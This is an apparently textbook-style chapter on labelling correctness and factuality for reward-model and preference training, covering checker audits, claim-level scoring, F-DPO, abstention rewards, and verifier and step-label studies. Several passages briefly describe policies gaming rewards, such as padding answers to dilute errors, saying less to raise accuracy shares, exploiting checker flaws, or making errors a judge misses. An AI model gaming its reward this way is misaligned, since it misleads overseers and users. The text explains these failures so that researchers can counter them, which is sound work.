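Suppose a policy solves the shirt problem by halving the 20 and adding the resulting 10 to 40. Its answer, 50, matches the answer key, so the solution is labelled correct. But for a shirt that costs 30 dollars after a 25 percent discount, the same method gives 42.50 instead of 40. The label is accurate if it is meant to record only the final answer, but it is a false positive if it is meant to record sound reasoning, and the reward model may learn to favour a method that fails on other problems.

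Lucky correct answers are most common when guessing is easy. If a policy knows the answer to 40 percent of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it gets 55 percent right, and 27 percent of its right answers are lucky. Asking for a written answer instead of multiple choice eliminates most of these lucky answers.

A model that reads the reasoning can catch other cases. *Cliff* (2026) uses a teacher model to judge a policy's solutions, and the teacher agreed with an automatic checker on 85 to 90 percent of responses. In some of the disagreements, the answer was right but the teacher rejected the reasoning. The teacher can also be wrong, and a weaker teacher agreed with the checker less often, so the 10 to 15 percent disagreement rate doesn't measure how often reasoning is faulty.

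A cautious way to use such a judge is to drop chosen answers whose reasoning it rejects, without relabelling them as rejected answers. Another way to check the reasoning is to change the numbers in the question and see whether the same method still works. Labelling every step gives more detail but costs more.

### Auditing the labels

An audit of the checker should use answers from the current policy, because a checker that worked well on an older policy's answers may fail on new kinds of answer.

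1. Sample accepted and rejected answers separately, in each subject. A first look can be small. Zhu and Kang found 8 mislabelled answers in a sample of only 20.
2. Have two people check each answer without seeing the verdict, and ask a third to settle disagreements. They should solve the question themselves before looking at the key, since the key may be wrong.
3. Convert the results into error rates. Suppose that the checker accepted 30 percent of all answers, and that the audit finds 3 percent of accepted answers wrong and 5 percent of rejected answers right. Then 32.6 percent of all answers are really right. The false negative rate is 3.5 / 32.6, or 10.7 percent, the false positive rate is 0.9 / 67.4, or 1.3 percent, and J is 0.88.
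4. Report the uncertainty. Finding no errors in 100 random answers shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate in that group is below about 3 percent.
5. Compare acceptance rates by style. If the checker accepts polished wrong answers as often as plain right ones, the reward model can't learn to prefer the plain right ones from these labels, whatever the value of J.
6. Test the checker on an empty reply, a single symbol and a generic opening such as "Let me solve this step by step". A flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 will escape a random sample of 100 about 90 percent of the time, and a policy can still learn to exploit it.
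7. Correct the cause of each error, run the checker again on every stored answer, and audit a fresh sample. Repeat the audit whenever a new round of answers enters the dataset.

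## Labelling factual claims when there is no answer key

When there is no answer key for a program to check against, researchers usually label individual claims and use those labels to decide which answer to prefer. A short biography may make ten statements, of which seven are true, so neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes the whole biography well. Asking raters which of two biographies is more accurate is unreliable because raters overlook errors in confident text.

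### From claims to pairs

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. "Born in London in 1759" becomes two claims, because the city may be right and the year wrong.
2. A checker looks up each claim in a source, such as Wikipedia or a set of search results, and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found. "Not found" needs its own mark because a source can omit a true fact.
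3. A formula turns the marks into one score for the whole answer.
4. A program pairs several scored answers to the same question and marks the higher-scoring one in each pair as chosen.

Both answers usually contain errors, unlike in a correctness pair, and a small gap between their scores may be noise. If one biography has eight true claims in ten and another has seven, a checker that independently misjudges 10 percent of claims will score the better biography higher only 60 percent of the time, tie them 24 percent, and reverse them 16 percent. If the biographies have nine and five true claims, it will reverse them only about 0.5 percent of the time. Requiring a minimum gap between scores therefore removes many wrong labels.

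### Saying less or saying more

Here is a biography of the eighteenth-century writer Mary Wollstonecraft, split into ten claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| She was born in London | True |
| She was born in 1759 | True |
| She was an only child | False |
| She ran a school | True |
| She wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* | True |
| The book appeared in 1782 | False (1792) |
| She lived in Paris during the French Revolution | True |
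| She married William Godwin | True |
| Mary Shelley was her daughter | True |
| She died in 1807 | False (1797) |

Three other answers to the same question could be a cautious one with two claims, a long one with twenty, and one with only the seven true claims above.

| Answer | True | False | Share true | Number true | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two claims | 2 | 0 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
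| Ten claims | 7 | 3 | 70% | 7 | 4 |
| Twenty claims | 12 | 8 | 60% | 12 | 4 |
| Seven true claims | 7 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 7 |

If answers are scored by the share of their claims that are true, the two-claim answer ties with the best one, but if they are scored by the number of true claims, the twenty-claim answer ranks first despite its eight errors.

The same effect appears when a policy could add a claim with probability p of being true. Adding it raises the expected share of true claims only if p is greater than the current share, so it can never raise the share for an answer with no errors. The expected number of true claims rises for any p above zero. If the score adds one point for each true claim and subtracts k points for each false one, adding the claim raises the expected score when p is greater than k / (1 + k), which is 50 percent for k = 1 and 75 percent for k = 3.

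Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, observed both effects in reinforcement learning. They had two models each list the key points for every question and a third model merge the lists. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with different rewards. The coverage score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many key points an answer includes.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported claim | Coverage | Claims per answer |
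|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Full support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The combined reward improved both support and coverage, though it raised support much less than the strict reward did. Strict rewards shorten answers partly because longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, a ten-claim answer is free of errors 60 percent of the time and a twenty-claim answer 36 percent. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also gives a reward of 1 only if sources support everything in the answer, and relies on the KL penalty to preserve the original model's correct answers.

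*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that a policy can also dilute its errors by padding its answers with many extra claims. Its method counters this by grouping similar claims and weighting them by importance. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) requires each part of an answer to be necessary as well as correct.

### The first automatically ranked pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, showed early on that preference pairs could work without human labels. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 and Llama-2 models, which are now outdated. Their questions asked for biographies of 355 people and information about 200 medical conditions, with 59 people and 50 conditions held out for testing.

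Ten biographies or six medical answers were sampled for each training question. GPT-3.5 split each one into claims, and a small model checked the claims against Wikipedia. All the answers to a question were then paired with each other, and in each pair the answer with the larger share of supported claims was labelled as chosen. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, so the 296 biography questions in the training set give up to 13,320. The policies were then trained on these pairs with DPO.

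They also built preference pairs without a source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The score measures the model's confidence, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

| Llama-2 version | Biographies: true / false claims | Medical: true / false claims |
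|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |
| Pairs checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| Pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

Tian and colleagues scored answers by the share of claims that were true, but training on the Wikipedia pairs didn't make this policy give fewer true claims. The sampled answers were all short paragraphs, so saying less may have done little to raise the score. In biographies, training on the confidence pairs reduced the number of both true and false claims.

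Tian and colleagues used the same kind of automatic checker to produce the labels and to measure the results, so they also had people check the Llama-1 policy's answers against Wikipedia. In the human check, accuracy rose from 58 to 85 percent for biographies and from 66 to 84 percent for medical answers. The gain was therefore not just an artifact of the automatic checker.

### Correcting pairs that favour falsehoods

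Builders can also repair an existing preference dataset. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) did this for F-DPO, the method they present in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They had GPT-4o-mini label each answer in about 80,000 general preference pairs as factual or hallucinated (containing false claims). If the chosen answer was hallucinated and the rejected one factual, they swapped the two. They also added answers into which a language model had inserted plausible errors. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs.

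F-DPO also changes the loss when the two answers differ in factuality. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss becomes:

loss = −log σ(β(m − λ))

Ordinary DPO has λ = 0, and F-DPO also uses λ = 0 for pairs whose answers are equally factual. For the other pairs, Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100 in their main experiments. If β is 0.1 and m has reached 50, the pair's weight in the training update is less than 1 percent of its maximum under ordinary DPO, but more than 99 percent under F-DPO. Pairs that differ in factuality therefore keep influencing the model long after ordinary DPO would have nearly stopped learning from them.

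The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | DPO with swapped pairs | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

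Swapping the labels helped every model, but for two of them it mostly just reversed the harm from ordinary DPO. Most of the further gain came from the new loss term. The smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, gave more poor answers after F-DPO than before any of this training (11.6 percent, up from 9.8 percent).

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded these results, so a policy could have learned to make errors that GPT-4o-mini misses. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its grades and human grades on a sample. Results on TruthfulQA, which don't depend on this judge, also support the method. Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0 percent on multiple-choice questions before training, 47.2 percent after ordinary DPO and 58.5 percent after F-DPO.

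### Combining imperfect checks

Factual claims are easier to label in summarisation because they can be checked against the source document, but automatic measures of consistency with it are still unreliable. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) combined two of these measures, one that compares the meaning of sentences and one that tests whether the document implies the summary. It kept a pair of summaries only if both measures scored the same summary higher, which removed 27 to 37 percent of pairs.

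A ranking is more likely to be correct when two measures agree on it. If two independent measures each rank 75 percent of pairs correctly, they agree on 62.5 percent of pairs and rank 90 percent of those correctly. Real measures share some errors, so the benefit is smaller.

After DPO on these pairs, all three models' summaries of a set of news articles scored higher on AlignScore, a separate measure of consistency. BART, an older summarisation model, rose from 61.9 to 86.6, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model only from 82.5 to 83.2. Ye and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model gained least because the labels covered its summary but not the reasoning before it. Labelling pairs with a single measure sometimes made the Llama and DeepSeek models worse. Filtering by agreement usually helped, though not for every model and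 dataset.

BART also reached 86.6 with pairs of nearly identical summaries and 72.0 with pairs worded very differently, which is further evidence for matching style within pairs. However, summaries from models trained on pairs left out more detail, and a ChatGPT judge asked about overall quality preferred the supervised model's summaries in seven of eight comparisons.

### Reinforcement learning for factual answers

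Training on mathematics and code doesn't automatically make a model's statements about the world more accurate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that don't reason at length, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, search results supported 44.7 percent of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55.0 percent of DeepSeek-V3's, and 38.3 percent of QwQ-32B's, compared with 51.4 percent of Qwen2.5-32B's.

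Chen and colleagues trained for factuality directly, using a reward based on the share and number of supported claims and on whether a model judge preferred the answer to the original model's. They included the judge's preference to address a failure in an early policy, which, when asked who Leon Wildes is, replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many true facts about immigration law.

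They also made 3,700 DPO pairs. For each question, they took the two answers out of ten with the largest gap in the share of supported claims, provided the gap was above 10 points and the lengths differed by no more than 10 percent. All the trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B in the table had first learned to imitate the original model's most accurate answers.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
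|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| DPO pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| RL, share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| RL, share and number | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| RL, share and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Training on the pairs made claims about as accurate as reinforcement learning did, but a GPT-4o judge rated the resulting answers lower. This gap is only partly due to the pairs, because the best reinforcement learning run also included a judge's rating in its reward. When the share of supported claims was the only reward, reinforcement learning's win rate with the judge also fell below 50 percent.

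Chen and colleagues found that a policy rewarded only for factuality could learn to give much shorter and less detailed answers. In the share-only run in the table, the total number of claims per answer fell from 45.6 to 40.1, although the number of supported claims rose. The formula may have limited the loss of detail because it divides the supported claims by the total plus one. A single true claim therefore scores 0.50, while ten true claims score 0.91. The results were checked only automatically, not by humans.

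Other work checks the reasoning that comes before the answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a reward for the final answer, and *KnowRL* (2025) splits the reasoning into claims and checks them against a knowledge base. In the medical study *MedAgent-R1* (2026), rewarding only the final answer raised the correctness score by 0.60 but lowered the score for factual support by 0.43. Adding a reward for faithfulness to the evidence raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 and left correctness almost unchanged.

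### Facts the model never learned

All these methods select among answers the policy can already produce. The confidence pairs of Tian and colleagues, for example, reduced errors without adding any outside information. Pairs can make the true version of a fact more likely when the model has only partly learned it, but there is little to select when the model hasn't learned it at all.

A birthday is a good example because no pattern links it to anything else a model has learned. A policy that picks uniformly among 365 dates is right 0.27 percent of the time. With β at 0.5, even a perfect reward raises that to only 2 percent. The gain is limited to people whose birthdays are labelled, because those labels don't help the model predict anyone else's.

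Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend an argument from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to estimate how often models give false answers. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, they expect the model to answer at least 20 percent of birthday questions incorrectly after pretraining. The estimate applies to facts that follow no pattern and to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

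Training a model on reference answers that contain facts it doesn't know can make it less accurate. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on reference answers to factual questions and tested it on four question sets without search. Correct answers fell from 32.1 to 24.8 percent, and wrong answers rose from 53.1 to 75.2 percent. The researchers suggest that training a model on answers it doesn't know encourages it to answer beyond its knowledge.

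Changing the reward doesn't give the policy facts it lacks either. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for biographies without giving it a source, about 10 percent of answers were fully supported before training and under 1 percent after training with any of their rewards. Missing facts have to come from more pretraining or from documents the policy can consult, and without those the best it can do is decline to answer.

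### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A policy with a 30 percent chance of guessing a date correctly averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by replying "I don't know". Guessing is still better when the chance is 1 percent. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading declining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, and argue that this is why false answers persist after later training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

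Search reduces the number of facts a model lacks but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average than declining when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold and a matching penalty for errors. A model can then adapt to the threshold, and graders can check whether it declines when it should. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers don't fit neatly into right, wrong and declined, since a model can also hedge or omit a doubtful detail.

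The penalty follows from a short calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. Answering with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive when:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Cost of a wrong answer, λ | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a cost of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis.

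Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward using λ = 1. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when it used retrieved documents to answer factual questions from CRAG.

| Reward | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Right or wrong | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-way | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Without documents, the model trained with the three-way reward averaged 31.0 percent accuracy on four question sets, slightly below the 32.1 percent before training, while wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 20.5 percent. Most of that improvement came from the model declining to answer, so a benchmark that counts only right answers would not show it.

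The reward for declining also changes the threshold. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a for declining, the break-even confidence is (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried a = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which give thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 percent, and the policy declined 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 percent of questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats this reward as a setting to tune. *KARL* (2026) reports that policies learn to decline mainly from groups of samples that contain only wrong and declined answers. Under right-or-wrong grading, those groups provide no training signal because every answer gets the same reward.

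### Putting "I don't know" into pairs

A correctness pair contains one right and one wrong answer, so it carries no information about when a model should decline to answer. Adding pairs in which a right answer beats "I don't know" and pairs in which "I don't know" beats a wrong answer establishes the order of the three, but not how confident the model should be before it answers. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, declining could score either 0.5 or 0.9 and every pair would still be ranked correctly. But answering has the higher expected score only when the model's confidence is above 50 percent in the first case and above 90 percent in the second.

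Pairs can express the threshold if the dataset builder compares each sampled answer with "I don't know", marks the answer as chosen when it is right and the refusal as chosen when the answer is wrong, and counts each pair of the second kind λ times. For an answer with probability p of being right, the Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when:

score(answer) − score("I don't know") = logit p − log λ

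This difference is positive exactly when p exceeds λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 3, an answer that is 80 percent likely to be right scores 0.29 above the refusal, and one that is 70 percent likely scores 0.25 below it. The refusal also gives every question a common reference point, which ordinary correctness pairs don't provide.

The builder must keep questions that the policy always or never answers correctly. Dropping them, as one would when building ordinary correctness pairs, changes the share of sampled answers that are correct and so distorts the threshold.

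## Training the reward model on correctness labels

To train a reward model on correctness labels, developers must choose a loss function, whether to label whole answers or single steps, and whether the model outputs only a score or writes out its reasoning first. The labels they have limit which of these options will work.

### Pairs, single answers, or both

The Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), depends only on the difference between two scores. Classification treats each answer separately. The reward model converts its score into a probability that the answer is correct, p = σ(r). With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training minimises the cross-entropy:

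loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Developers can also add the two losses for each correctness pair:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − log σ(r(chosen)) − log σ(−r(rejected))

Here are the losses for the shirt question, where 50 is correct and 48 is wrong, at four possible sets of scores:

| Score of 50 | Score of 48 | Bradley-Terry | Classification, both answers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
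| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.13 | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.13 | 2.63 | 4.75 |

In the top row, the Bradley-Terry loss is already close to zero, even though the wrong answer, 48, has a score of 1, which corresponds to a 73 percent chance of being right. The classification loss keeps pushing that score down.

Bradley-Terry training preserves the order of answers to one question and the gap in their log-odds. Classification can also preserve each answer's probability of being correct, which a system needs if it is to notice that every candidate is probably wrong. But this works only if the training data keep the policy's own mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on correctness pairs alone, so that half the answers to every question are right. If the policy's real success rate on a question is a, the classifier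 learns:

score = logit p − logit a

A score of 3 then means an answer has a 93 percent chance of being right on the shirt question, where a is 0.4, but only a 17 percent chance on a question where a is 0.01. Keeping the natural mix of correct and incorrect answers fixes this, but part of the model's accuracy can then come from recognising hard questions.

The formula also shows that the two parts of the summed loss don't conflict on correctness pairs. Adding a constant to all of a question's rewards doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, and the classification loss sets that constant to −logit a. With unlimited data the extra terms wouldn't change the ranking, so they can improve it only by affecting how the model trains on limited data.

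*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves a related result for models that predict a numerical score for each answer. Lowering the squared error on individual answers also lowers an upper bound on the error in comparing pairs. The reverse doesn't hold, because adding 10 to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged but makes the individual scores inaccurate.

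Training on pairs needn't take more computation than training on single answers. *AceMath* took six answers to each problem, k of them correct, and averaged the Bradley-Terry loss over all k(6 − k) pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. With three correct answers, that gives nine pairs from six scores, whereas processing each pair separately would take 18 scores.

### Verifiers for grade-school mathematics

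In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI gave the first large demonstration that correctness labels could train a useful reward model, which they called a verifier. They used GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters and released the GSM8K dataset for this work.

The policy was first fine-tuned on the 7,500 training problems for only two passes, because longer training made its samples less varied. It then generated 100 solutions to each problem, about 750,000 in all, and a program labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. The reward model was trained on individual solutions, not pairs, with a squared-error loss. Using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference. Continuing to train the reward model on ordinary text prediction over the solutions improved its judgments.

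At test time, the policy generated 100 solutions to each problem and the reward model selected one. With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter policy that generated one solution per problem. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain with a 30-fold increase in model size.

The gain depended on the amount of training data. With few training problems, choosing answers with the reward model was no better than fine-tuning alone. Cobbe and colleagues think the reward model memorised the correct answers before it learned to recognise good reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter reward models needed fewer problems than the smaller ones to become useful.

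Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large policy with a small reward model did much better than a small policy with a large reward model. A small model that can't solve the problems can still help choose among solutions, but they suspect it relies on coarse signs of quality. Such signs may stop working when the policy changes.

### V-STaR

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pairs would train a better reward model than single labels. It used older models, Llama 2 and Code Llama, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 16 solutions per problem and was then trained on the correct ones. Earlier self-improvement methods discarded the wrong solutions, but *V-STaR* paired every correct solution with every wrong one for the same problem and trained a reward model on the pairs with DPO. It then ranked new solutions by the probability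 this model assigned to each text.

For comparison, a classifier in the style of Cobbe and colleagues was trained on the same solutions. On GSM8K, the classifier's selections stopped improving beyond four candidate answers, while the DPO model's continued to improve. On a set of programming problems, the classifier fell behind the DPO model beyond 16 candidates.

DPO did better in this one setting, but the result doesn't settle whether to train on pairs or single labels. Hosseini and colleagues trained only small sets of added weights (LoRA), and the two models differed in both their loss and how they computed a score. Razin and colleagues later found that DPO-style reward models depended more on exact wording than ordinary reward models did.

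Collecting the data in three rounds of 16 samples also produced a better reward model than collecting 48 samples in one round, probably because later policies made mistakes that were harder to spot. A fourth round on the programming problems added only 0.3 points. V-STaR beat earlier self-improvement and verification methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 points in programming.

After a small number of DPO updates, the model's accuracy at solving problems started to fall, while the accuracy of the answers it selected as a judge kept rising. Hosseini and colleagues therefore kept the policy and the reward model separate.

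### Eurus and its pairs

*Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduces UltraInteract, a much larger set of correctness pairs, and Eurus, a family of models trained on it. UltraInteract contains 86,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and 220,000 pairs. Every problem came from a dataset with known solutions, so no one had to judge which answer was better. The researchers chose problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve.

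The dataset starts with one correct and one wrong attempt at each problem. After the wrong attempt, the model received the output of its code and a critique from GPT-4, which had the reference solution. The model then tried again, producing another correct and wrong pair, and this continued for up to five turns. The result is a tree in which each wrong attempt branches into a new pair.

Correct attempts were hard to find. If 20 samples contained none, the researchers tried stronger models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, and finally showed the model the reference solution. They also drew the two attempts in each pair from different models to increase variety. Both choices can give the reward model a shortcut, which is to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of judging whether it is correct, because the correct answers to the hardest problems come disproportionately from stronger models or models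 that had seen the solution. Yuan and colleagues discarded code with syntax errors to remove one such shortcut.

When Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on the pairs of correct and incorrect answers, its average score across 12 tests fell from 46.5 to 44.5. Two other preference losses, KTO and NCA, raised it to 48.8 and 48.1. Under DPO, the implicit rewards of both answers in a pair fell, but the loss still improved because the incorrect answer's reward fell faster. Under KTO and NCA, the correct answer's reward rose. The researchers concluded that the absolute level of the reward matters more in reasoning than in conversation, because a problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones.

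They therefore trained their reward model with the summed loss above on UltraInteract and with plain Bradley-Terry on the general preference pairs, which included 340,000 from UltraFeedback and about 3,000 from UltraSafety, a safety dataset. They then removed one component at a time. The table shows accuracy on three parts of RewardBench and agreement with human judgments of mathematics answers on the AutoJ benchmark.

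| Version | Reasoning | Hard chat | Safety | AutoJ mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 87.0 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 62.5 |
| Without the absolute terms | 77.5 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 59.7 |
| Without Bradley-Terry | 84.2 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 66.7 |
| Without UltraSafety | 81.7 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 61.1 |
| UltraInteract alone | 73.4 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 58.3 |

The absolute terms raised the reasoning score by 9.5 points. Removing the Bradley-Terry term lowered that score by less and raised the AutoJ mathematics score, so the term mainly helped on hard chat questions. But the table also shows that 3,000 safety pairs raised the reasoning score by more than 5 points, which is hard to explain and suggests that single runs vary a good deal. If part of that gain is chance, part of the 9.5 points may be too.

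Training on UltraInteract's correctness pairs alone gave the lowest reasoning score, so the pairs worked best alongside general preferences. The Eurus reward model, trained with these pairs, improved the answers of a separate 7-billion-parameter policy on two mathematics and two programming tests. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model almost five times larger, made the same policy's answers to MATH problems worse.

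### Labelling steps as well as answers

An outcome label applies to a whole solution, even if most of it is right. Suppose the policy answers the shirt question in three steps: "The discount leaves 80 percent of the original price. So the original price is 80 percent of 40. That is 32 dollars." The outcome label marks all three steps as wrong, while step labels show that the mistake is in the second.

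A reward model can learn from step labels by minimizing the classification loss summed over the steps. Suppose a solution has a correct first step and an incorrect second step. If the model gives them 0.9 and 0.6 chances of being correct, the losses are 0.11 and 0.92, so most of the correction goes to the incorrect step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared reward models trained on outcome labels and on step labels, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The outcome-trained reward model learned from 96 solutions per problem, labelled by whether the final answer was correct. For the step-trained model, people read 1,560 solutions and marked the first major mistake in each, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers initialized the step-trained model from the outcome-trained one because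 they had so few step labels.

They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a correct final answer, how often the reasoning contained an error. The policy in these rows was trained on human-written solutions.

| Choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Reasoning error despite right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
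| Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The differences between the two reward models are too small to conclude much from. The outcome-trained model's reasoning error rate was 0.6 percent if both raters had to see an error and 8.3 percent if only one did.

The reward model trained on outcome labels also learned to judge individual steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

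The outcome-trained reward model reduced errors when its scores were used as the reward in reinforcement learning. The starting policy had seen only five worked examples. Rewarding correct final answers directly led to 12.4 percent reasoning errors and 16.6 percent wrong final answers, while using the reward model's scores led to 5.5 percent and 13.8 percent. A learned reward can therefore reduce errors even when an answer key exists.

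The classifiers' scores were also comparable across questions. When the system declined to answer the 30 percent of questions on which its best solution scored lowest, the share of wrong answers among the rest fell from 14.1 to 2.7 percent.

### Many more step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a GPT-4 base model, the harder MATH dataset and far more labels. Its PRM800K dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error. They mostly saw solutions with wrong final answers that the current reward model scored highly, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

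Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. The product estimates the chance that every step is correct, but it favours short solutions. If each step has a probability of 0.98, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.67.

The step-trained model found correct solutions to 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems when choosing from a large pool of samples. The outcome-trained model did only slightly better than a majority vote, although it had about ten times as many training solutions. Step labels also came first on recent exams that the base model couldn't have seen, although outcome labels did worse than a majority vote on the three AP exams:

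| Exam | Majority vote | Outcome labels | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled test with smaller models. They used the large step-trained model to label one shared set of solutions, either step by step or as a whole, and compared both with labels based only on the final answer. Step labels performed best at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large model came second because they didn't mark solutions as correct when faulty reasoning led to the right answer. In the same setting, selecting convincing wrong solutions for labeling made step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

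Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier one from Uesato and colleagues to scale. Uesato and colleagues compared a few step labels with many outcome labels, and the two do about equally well. The advantage of step labels appears as their number grows.

### Cheaper step labels and what they measure

Human step labels are expensive. Lightman's team collected 1.09 million and kept 800,000, and labellers first had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75 percent of a set of test questions.

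Later work mostly automates step labeling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method in which a model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. With 8 continuations for each of 16 steps, one solution needs 128 extra samples. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method uses binary search to find the first error. In this example, that could cut the number of extra samples to about 32.

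Liu and colleagues point out that these labels measure a step's value rather than its correctness. "The sale price is 40 dollars" is a correct first step in the shirt solution, but the policy reaches 50 only about 40 percent of the time from there, so the label is 0.4. A false step could get the same label if the policy's later steps usually don't use it. Some methods reduce such errors by keeping a label only when a model judge agrees with it, and others train separate outputs for value and correctness.

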